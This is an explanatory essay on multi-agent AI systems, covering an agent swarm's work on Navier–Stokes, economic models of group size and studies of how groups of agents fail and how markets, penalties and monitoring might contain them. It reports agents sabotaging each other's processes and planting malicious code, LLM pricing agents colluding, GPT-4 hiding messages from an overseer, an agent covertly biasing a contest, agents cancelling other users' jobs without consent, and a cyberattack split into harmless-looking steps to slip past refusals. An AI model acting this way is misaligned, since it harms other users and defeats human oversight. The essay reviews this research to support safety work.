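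The run also shows how much people can contribute to a group of agents. OpenAI's researchers first assigned the agents all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. In Bratton's terms, this was a society of agents and people, with people deciding where to focus.

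Better individual models also account for much of the success. OpenAI started the project partly because its new model had done well on tests, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and more to what a single agent can do over a long task. They also report that when OpenAI trains agents to work together, the agents easily fall into working independently. This is a local optimum, because working alone is better than dividing the work badly.

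A mathematical proof is also unusually well suited to a large group of agents. Only one approach has to succeed, and once the proof is in a form that a computer can check, thousands of failed attempts only waste money. Someone who uses 10,000 agents to redesign a city's bus network has no such check, and the agents' plans for each route also have to work together.

### Whether cheap specialists will win

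Groups of agents might spread even if they rarely outperform the best model, because they might cost less. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable general models are too expensive for most tasks. A business that sorts invoices doesn't need a model that can do research-level mathematics, so it will buy a cheaper specialised agent that is good enough. If many businesses do this, developers will build many specialists, and patchwork AGI could emerge from them.

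Falling prices weaken this argument but don't refute it. If a company processes ten million invoices a year, and a general model costs $1 per invoice while a specialist costs 10 cents, the specialist saves $9 million a year. If both prices fall by a factor of ten, it saves $900,000. If they fall by a factor of ten again, it saves only $90,000, although it is still a tenth of the price of the general model. At some point, the saving no longer covers the cost of training the specialist, testing it and keeping it up to date. But companies will use far more AI as it gets cheaper, which makes small savings per task worth having again.

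Coordination also adds to the cost. Suppose a team of specialists costs a fifth as much per token as the general model. If it needs nearly four times as many tokens, as the centralised teams did, it still saves about 23%. If it needs about six times as many, as the hybrid teams did, it costs about 23% more than the general model. The argument is therefore strongest for jobs that one specialist can do alone, which require only a way to choose the right specialist.

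Since Tomašev and colleagues wrote, general models have become much better at long tasks, so they can do more of the jobs that once seemed to need a team. Laboratories also sell smaller, cheaper versions of their general models, so a specialist has to cost less than the best model on the market and also be better or cheaper than these smaller models.

Specialised models keep an advantage where AI laboratories lack the necessary knowledge. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay in favour of such models, points out that much expertise is in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, whose staff rarely know how to train a model. General models became "the path of least resistance" partly because spending money was easier than bringing these experts together with AI developers. The essay predicts that this will change as AI assistants and online services make it easier for experts to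 adapt models themselves. If this is right, specialised models will spread more because of the expertise they contain than because of their price.

The cost argument is a better reason to expect networks of AI systems than to aim for them. If businesses find that specialized systems save money, they will buy those systems even if no laboratory has made a network its goal.

### When a larger group is worth having

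Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind have built an economic model of how a group's ability depends on its size. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is how well agents work with others. In their model, greater competence makes groups of every size more productive, while better coordination makes larger groups worthwhile.

The simplest example from Imas and colleagues has only human workers. Each coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and each writer scores the reverse. The work needs both skills, and weakness in either limits the whole job. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units, and each coder in a firm of six coders produces 5.0. In a firm of three coders and three writers, each worker produces 13.8, although nobody has become more skilled. They call this "mosaic intelligence". When two coordinators join twelve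 such specialists, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0, although the coordinators are poor at both tasks and would come last in any test of individuals.

In the example, the output of each worker in a firm of *m* workers is

*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

where *L* is the group's competence, *c* is its members' average coordination and φ is 1.75. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which rise quickly at first and then level off. The last term represents the difficulty of working with more colleagues. As long as *c* is below 1, the best size for a firm is φ/(1−*c*) − 1. If *c* is 0.75, the best size is six. If it is 0.9, the best size is between 16 and 17, and if it is 0.99, it is 174.

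When *c* is greater than 1, there is no best group size, because each new member makes all the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". In a large enough market, such AI would form one giant firm, even if each AI were only moderately skilled. AI that surpasses everyone at every task but coordinates only as well as the average human would still work best in groups of about seven.

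This could explain how teams can do poorly in experiments while a group of 10,000 solves a famous problem. With average human coordination, about 0.78 in the example, the formula gives each agent in a group of 10,000 only about a quarter of the output it would have in a group of seven, but the whole group produces about 370 times as much as the group of seven. Splitting the agents into small groups would be much better for sorting invoices, but a laboratory with enough money may accept the waste for a single proof that nobody can divide into separate small jobs.

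Imas and colleagues say that their results follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, and they admit that the exact formula is somewhat arbitrary. Their model has a threshold because they treat coordination as a single quantity that can pass 1. Real agents might be very good at sharing code but bad at noticing that another agent has misunderstood the task, so they might work well in huge groups on some projects and badly in small groups on others.

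The model also treats all AI agents as copies of one system. Copies may coordinate better than people because they represent information in the same way, can pass on a complete record of their work and have no careers to advance. But they have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they can't combine different skills as the coders and writers do. A group built from several different AI models has more variety, but its members probably communicate less easily.

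Imas and colleagues think current AI is still fairly poor at coordinating, and they leave open when, if ever, it will cross the threshold, a question to be settled by experiment. Imas writes in a note on the project that most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination. Laboratories could measure it by giving the same kind of job to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and checking whether output per agent rises or falls.

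## Why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Groups of agents need their own tests of safety as well as ability. A group can be unsafe even when every member was found safe when tested alone. Groups aren't always worse, since agents can also catch one another's mistakes.

One reason is that a harmful job can consist of harmless parts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone could split a cyberattack into steps and give each step to a different model. Each model might refuse to carry out the whole attack, but it sees only its own step. Another reason is that agents in a group have to react to each other, and a few thousand of them will create situations that no tester thought to try.

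### Why alignment usually starts with one system

Most alignment methods train or check one model at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The person judging an answer can tell whether it is rude or dangerous, but not what would happen if a thousand agents gave it to a thousand users who all wanted the same appointment. Tomašev and colleagues list other methods designed for a single system, including chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This monitoring could miss harm that agents cause together if each one's reasoning looks fine.

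Safety research had good reasons to start with single systems. Hammond and colleagues point out that making even one system safe is still an unsolved problem, and that groups of advanced agents used to be rare or worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. A developer can also retrain its own model, but not the other companies' agents that its model will interact with.

Hammond and colleagues call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. An agent can meet this definition and still harm everyone else. Under a broader definition that also includes society's intentions, the same agent would not be fully aligned.

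In June, Google DeepMind (2026) invited outside researchers to work on detecting dangerous properties of whole populations of agents, so even a large laboratory regards this as an open problem. Hammond and colleagues divide group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

### Miscoordination

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues tested this by training one version of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, even though each model followed its own rule correctly. Models without this training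 failed in only two. The models are old and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting rules, so the experiment shows how miscoordination works but not how common it will be.

Agents that can talk should find such problems easier. If they all want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. But they also have to know what is worth saying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were each known to only one agent. One agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the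 50% expected from guessing.

### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Examples include war and the overuse of a shared resource.

Suppose ten agents, each working for a different user, can each draw once on a shared resource. A draw gives the agent's own user a benefit of 3 and causes a loss of 5, which the ten users share equally at 0.5 each. Drawing therefore leaves the agent's user 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 better off than not drawing, whatever the other agents do. But if all ten agents draw, each user ends up with 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, which is worse than the 0 each would have if no agent had drawn.

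Suppose a developer tests one of these agents with a single user who bears the whole cost. A draw would leave that user with 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent declines. The agent appears careful in this test, but with the same aim it will draw once it shares the resource with nine others. The problem grows with the group, because an agent that considers only its own user will make any draw that earns more than that user's share of the cost. That share is 0.5 in a group of ten and 0.05 in a group of a hundred.

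Experiments with language models have produced this kind of overuse. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 15 models that had to share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that agents sharing finite resources can produce unsafe results even if each is aligned.

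Agents that run on the same model may be especially prone to this because they tend to react to a situation in the same way. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. That did little harm, but in another experiment agents had to share a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests to the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

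Conflict can also start from instructions that are harmless on their own. Anthropic instructed three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, disabled accounts and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

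### Collusion

Sometimes people want agents to compete. Shoppers, for example, pay less when sellers undercut one another than when they collude to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs in a simulated market would learn to collude without being told to and without communicating.

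The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with an estimated value *Q* for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation was the set of prices that the sellers had recently charged. After each round, a program updated one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (π + δ × best *Q* in *s*′)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the program chose, π is the profit it made and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The learning rate α sets how far one round changes the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the profit is 12, the best estimate in the next situation is 100, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 90) = 100.2. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random.

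Because later profits count, a program can learn that cutting its price today reduces its profits in later rounds. Pairs of programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues treat this punishment as the sign of real collusion, because high prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete.

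Testing one program against a fixed price could not reveal this behaviour, because a rival that never reacts can't punish anyone. Collusion decreased with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices started to rise much earlier. A real market might change before such simple programs had time to learn.

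Agents based on language models collude much faster. In a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, Anthropic found that agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests collusion, though margins alone don't show how the algorithms reacted to one another.

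Collusion could also undermine the many AI safety proposals that rely on one AI system to check another. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents can also behave less ethically together than alone when they all run on the same model and work for the same employer. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but kept less closely to ethical standards. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a task tended to overlook the ethical limits on the whole task.

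*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

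No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The result therefore showed which goal the agents had favoured.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a manager divided the job among eight coders who couldn't message one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the other two models.

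The second task was to build a news recommender, which had to balance views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's strength or from a good result on a different task.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. A coder in charge of one part of the program tended to leave problems in other parts alone. Developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here it meant that no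 agent took responsibility for the patients' safety.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix, the difference fell to four points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. However, the model that rated the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its ratings, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

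Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to repair the teams. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the repaired teams caught than the original team did, averaged across models.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding a group chat | 12.5 |
| Having the manager write a safety document | 15.2 |
| Making one coder the safety lead | 26.4 |
| Adding both the document and the lead | 31.8 |
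| Using a single agent instead | 24.1 |

The gain from the group chat may have been due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The safety lead differed from these measures because it gave one agent both the responsibility and the authority to change any file. The document seems to have made coders more cautious without making them test more. Even with both changes, teams running on Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind the single agent on the news task.

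A single agent is an imperfect standard, because the teams that missed more cases also saved money, which the instructions also asked for. But few hospitals would want that tradeoff without knowing about it. The study is also limited to Claude models.

### One agent each or one agent for everyone

The coders had one employer and one set of goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. They created 77 scenarios in four settings:

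- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone has to move and rebook a routine patient for each of them.
- A group of friends or colleagues arranges a food order, a restaurant table or a trip through personal assistants.

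Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. In the table, each pair of figures lists Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The budget and deadline figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one.

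| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | Depended on team size |
| Software deadline | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 | 95.3 / 91.8 |

In the personal assistant setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

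The teams failed for different reasons. In large teams, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of the group's total output would reward behaviour that the affected users had good reason to object to.

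At the clinic, many agents offered patients a place on a waiting list or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Letting agents message each other directly didn't necessarily help, perhaps partly because they could already share information through patients' notes. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

Among the personal assistants, the problem was often timing. Someone had nearly always sent the user's request to the ordering agent, but in a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before the message had entered its context. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without the check.

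A team lead helped most with the computing budget. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent, but the largest teams still did not. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference for the personal assistants.

### Whether better agents would be enough

A sceptic can reply that many of these failures come from badly designed agents, or from giving every user their own agent. If so, developers might reduce the failures by aligning each agent better or by having all the agents serve one principal. Most of the evidence also comes from simulations, although Paliskara and colleagues note that groups of agents have caused serious harm in real incidents.

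Hammond and colleagues partly agree. They expect agents to miscoordinate less as they get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents can then pursue selfish aims more effectively.

Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages gives the sceptic some support. Anthropic ran it 120 times with each model, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. But the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up. In one of these runs, the Rust agent's reasoning shows that it looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour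 Rust. The contest stopped the fighting but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled.

The clinic results are better evidence for the sceptic. Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams then did better than the single agent had, without a lead or any new way to communicate. But the researchers tested these instructions only on the teams, so a single agent might have improved as well. They also had the advantage of writing the instructions after seeing how the teams failed.

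Better alignment could also solve the problem of the ten draws, but only if agents care enough about other users as well as their own. Suppose an agent counts a loss to any other user as *w* times the same loss to its own user. A draw gains its own user 2.5 and loses the other nine users 4.5 in total, so the agent will hold back only if 4.5*w* is greater than 2.5, or *w* is above about 0.56. An agent that cares about strangers a third as much as about its own user would still draw. Each time an agent holds back, its user misses out on 2.5, and some users would switch to a more selfish agent. Developers would have to align nearly all the agents in this way, or someone would have to change the rules so that drawing no longer benefited an agent's own user.

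Having one principal removes conflicts of interest between agents. An agent serving all ten users equally would never make a draw that cost them more than it earned. But other problems remain. The sepsis coders all worked for one principal and still missed patients that a single agent would have caught. Rival businesses are also unlikely to let a shared agent decide whose interests to put first. A single principal would make the pricing problem worse, because one owner of all the shops could charge the full monopoly price, which is higher than the price the programs reached by colluding.

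## What safety work for networks would consist of

Well-aligned agents can still fail as a group, so several research teams want to change the agents' environment too, including the rules, the records and the powers of the people in charge. In the most detailed proposal, from Tomašev and colleagues, AI agents would trade and work together in markets that people design for this purpose, with four layers of protection.

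| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or unprofitable | Controlled environments, fees, deposits |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to attack, a dependable off switch |
| Monitoring and oversight | Notice and stop what the other layers miss | Live tracking of risks, human overseers who can intervene |
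| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Liability law, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The proposal combines four layers of safeguards because no single measure is expected to be enough. If each layer missed 10% of dangerous events and the misses were independent, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. If every layer missed the same events, one in ten would get through. The proposal therefore depends on the layers' failures being largely unrelated. That condition is hard to meet because several layers use AI models to monitor other AI models, and a weakness shared by these models could affect several layers at once.

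### Five measures inside the market

An accounting firm that wants its agent to take on work in such a market would first have to register the agent. The agent would get a cryptographic identifier, a code that others can't forge, and a central directory would link it to the firm's verified legal identity. The link would also cover any helpers the agent creates. Without registration, an agent that cheated could come back under a new name.

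Registration shows who owns an agent, but not whose mistake caused a loss. If the accounting agent relied on figures from a second agent, which had relied on a third, their owners could all blame one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole, but someone would still have to decide which agents count as one firm.

The agent then works in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet, real banks and critical infrastructure. It can fetch outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks outputs such as payments before they take effect. A sealed sandbox would be safer but nearly useless, since the firm wants its agent to file real tax returns. Every channel that makes the market useful could also let something harmful out, which the proposal calls the leakage problem.

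Tomašev and colleagues admit that human checkers may not be able to keep up either. If agents made a million consequential requests a day and each check took two minutes, checking them all would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. A highly capable group of agents might also try to overwhelm or manipulate the checkers.

Before a high-risk job, the agent has to put down a deposit. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to whoever suffered the harm or to an insurance pool. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which penalties deter even a purely selfish agent:

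*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the chance that misconduct leads to a penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from misconduct. If an agent could gain $500 by cheating and had a 10% chance of losing its deposit as a result, the deposit would have to be at least $5,000. With a 50% chance, $1,000 would be enough. Weak monitoring therefore requires larger deposits, which a small firm might not be able to afford even if its agent is honest.

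The market also charges agents a fee for harm to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. Such a fee could solve the problem of the ten draws, in which each draw gave the agent's own user 2.5 but left the other nine users worse off by 4.5 in total. If the market charged 4.5 per draw, the agent's user would end up 2 worse off, so even an agent that served only its own user would have no reason to draw.

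The proposal's example is a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes every later search require more computation and return less accurate results. A program would compare the meaning of each submitted text with that of the verified entries already there. Text that was 95% redundant would incur a high fee, while new information that others could verify would incur a low one.

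But repetition can be valuable. If two laboratories measure the same thing and agree, the second result is mostly redundant but makes the first more trustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the right fee depends heavily on the situation, and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information.

Finally, circuit breakers slow or stop activity that looks dangerous, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. The trigger might be a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusually large share of the computing power. Responses would start small, such as limiting the speed of particular agents, and in the worst case would pause everything except essential work. Activity would resume fully only after someone had worked out what had happened.

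Agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, so the proposal recommends keeping the triggers secret and changing them. But this would also make it harder for honest owners to avoid setting them off.

### What each agent still needs

Individual agents would still need safety work alongside these measures. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to be aligned, to resist manipulation by other agents and to stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Stopping is harder in a network because an agent may have passed parts of its job to others, so the market needs a way to find and stop those parts too. Alignment methods would also need adjusting, since most prepare a model to deal with people rather than with other agents.

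Safety checks take time and computing power, so safer agents may lose business to cheaper ones. Suppose a careful agent charges $1.10 for a job and a careless one charges $1.00. Buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the careless one. Under the proposal, a safety certificate would let the careful agent charge more. This should work if the buyer suffers when a job goes wrong, but not if the harm falls on someone else.

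Compulsory insurance could deal with that case. If insurers charged the careless agent 20 cents more per job, the careful one would become the cheaper choice. But insurers would have to price the risk of jobs that no agent had done before, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that the risks of complex tasks are sometimes impossible to estimate in advance.

### Noticing general ability in a network

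A laboratory can test a model for general ability before releasing it, but a network may have nobody responsible for testing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams can do, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map the network as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each exchange, and look for "intelligence cores", which are stable clusters whose members communicate heavily. The map would be hard to keep up to date, because owners delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can act through helpers.

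Researchers have tried versions of both methods on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result that is better than the best member could achieve alone. The researchers used agents that looked like ordinary members to post 2,158 very hard exam questions, and only 35 received any comments. The discussions of those 35 reached the right answer 8.6% of the time. Two models that commonly power Moltbook's agents got 14.3% and 20.0% of the same questions right on their own.

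Easier tasks helped to explain the failure by showing that the agents could often combine information from others but rarely tried to. In 103 posts, Li and colleagues asked a school arithmetic question and had other planted agents supply the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no outside reply, but 11 of the 12 attempts to answer the other ten were correct. The researchers also started 50 counting threads, in which an agent only had to post the next number, and received six correct replies.

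This limits the test's value as a safety warning. A regulator would want to know what a network could do if someone organised it well, and a better orchestrator might suddenly make it more capable. A positive result might also come from the number of agents alone.

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, studied the graph of interactions on Moltbook. In a typical discussion, one popular agent attracted comments from others that did not respond to one another. On a scale where 1 means all members of a group participate equally, Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference. They found a few dominant agents with many spectators, which is quite unlike an intelligence core.

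They also found that 66.1% of the agents showed at least one of four signs of common control, such as duplicated content or synchronised posting. Removing these accounts shrank the average discussion from about ten members to between five and six. Some of the accounts may have been independent, since agents running on the same model could easily write similar posts. A graph is hard to interpret without knowing which accounts share an owner, so this kind of monitoring depends on registration.

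Another method looks for information that only the group has. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures how much the behaviour of three agents reveals about the group's result, and subtracts what the most informative pair reveals:

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − max(*I*₂)

Suppose three agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the result is whether their total is odd. Knowing any two of the choices doesn't help predict the result, but knowing all three determines it, so *G*₃ is one bit, the information in a fair coin flip. If the agents are copies that always pick the same number, knowing two choices is as informative as knowing all three, and *G*₃ is zero. The measure can therefore distinguish some kinds of coordination from simply having more agents. Estimates of measures like this tend to be too high when there is little data, so researchers compare them with results from shuffled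 data.

Coordination doesn't guarantee ability, however. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which agents made guesses without seeing one another's and learned only whether the group as a whole was too high or too low. Groups did better only when their members both played different roles and worked towards the same goal. A detector that looked for just one of these could flag a group that achieves very little.

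### Institutional alignment

Tomašev and colleagues rely mainly on markets. Evans and colleagues also want digital versions of courts and bureaucracies, an approach they call institutional alignment. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that such correction can't scale to billions of agents. But a developer can train a model once and every agent that runs on it inherits the result, so the number of agents is less of an obstacle than the training's failure to account for how they affect one another.

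Institutional alignment would apply the courtroom idea to safety by giving agents roles with duties and limits, and checking that each agent keeps to its role. The sepsis experiment gives this some support, because appointing a safety lead helped more than telling every coder to take responsibility.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules work better with penalties. They simulated a market with two products and two firms, each run by an AI agent. In every round, the agents decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The agents could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm largely left one product to the other.

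The gain from dividing the market can be calculated for the earlier experiment on which they based theirs. In that experiment, a product's price was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* was the total amount of it that both firms made. In one version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. If both firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 per round and customers pay about 63 a unit. If each makes only its cheaper product and sets the most profitable quantity, it earns 1,800 and customers pay 70.

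The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, nothing discouraged collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions banned it. In the third, a program watched the quantities for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn back good standing, and a permanent log recorded every step.

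| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was worse with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The program issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the penalties did not work by threat alone.

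The researchers' measure of success has a weakness. The collusion score was based on the same two patterns that the program penalised, which were firms specialising and firms dominating a product. The agents may partly have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. Profits fell by about 16%, which suggests more competition, but fines may account for some of the drop. The prices customers paid would be a better test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out a great deal, such as contracts and new competitors.

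Evans and colleagues also propose that AI systems should audit other AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They doubt that human staff with spreadsheets could catch collusion between AI trading systems. But an auditor needs some independence from what it audits. If the company and the labour department used the same model, both might overlook the same discrimination.

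### Norms for people who disagree

Institutions need rules to enforce, and people disagree about what those rules should be. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one set of values given enough time and information. They expect disagreement to last. For instance, some people think a fair division gives everyone the same amount, while others would divide by need or effort. Societies cope through courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise, which people can accept without sharing the values behind them.

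Leibo and colleagues compare the usual alignment researcher, who looks for a true set of values, to an astronomer. They would prefer researchers to work like tailors, who stitch different pieces of cloth together. In their view, AI should behave in ways that suit its setting. A comedy-writing assistant may risk a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. A single system that has to suit every setting will tend to be bland, however capable it is, so they prefer many systems adapted to different settings.

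Leibo and colleagues propose four principles. AI systems should know enough about their surroundings to judge what is appropriate. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Authority over them should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. The first principle conflicts with privacy, since an assistant that knows who is in the room has to collect information about them. Leibo and colleagues suggest technical protections, such as processing the data on the user's device.

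It is less clear who would speak for a community. If a school's governors and its pupils want different things from a teaching assistant, "community norms" may just mean the governors' norms. Spreading authority could help, but only if the pupils have some of it.

A powerful AI might also manipulate the feedback it is supposed to learn from. Leibo and colleagues reply that feedback should come from many sources and become stronger when something tries to manipulate it. This describes a goal without explaining how to reach it. They doubt that anyone can remove the desire for power from every agent, so they would concentrate on preventing any person, AI or alliance from gaining overwhelming control. They still expect the developer of a shared base model to maintain basic safety limits, so their approach also needs some alignment of individual systems.

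### Advice from a distant future

Han, who warned that AGI could be a local optimum, also uses her imagined future to advise safety researchers to think of their work as "AI quality assurance", which would cover accuracy and usefulness as well as safety. She points out that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. A broader name might attract more people to the work, but it could also put clumsy answers in the same category as cyberattacks, and a team that has to raise average quality has little reason to study rare disasters.

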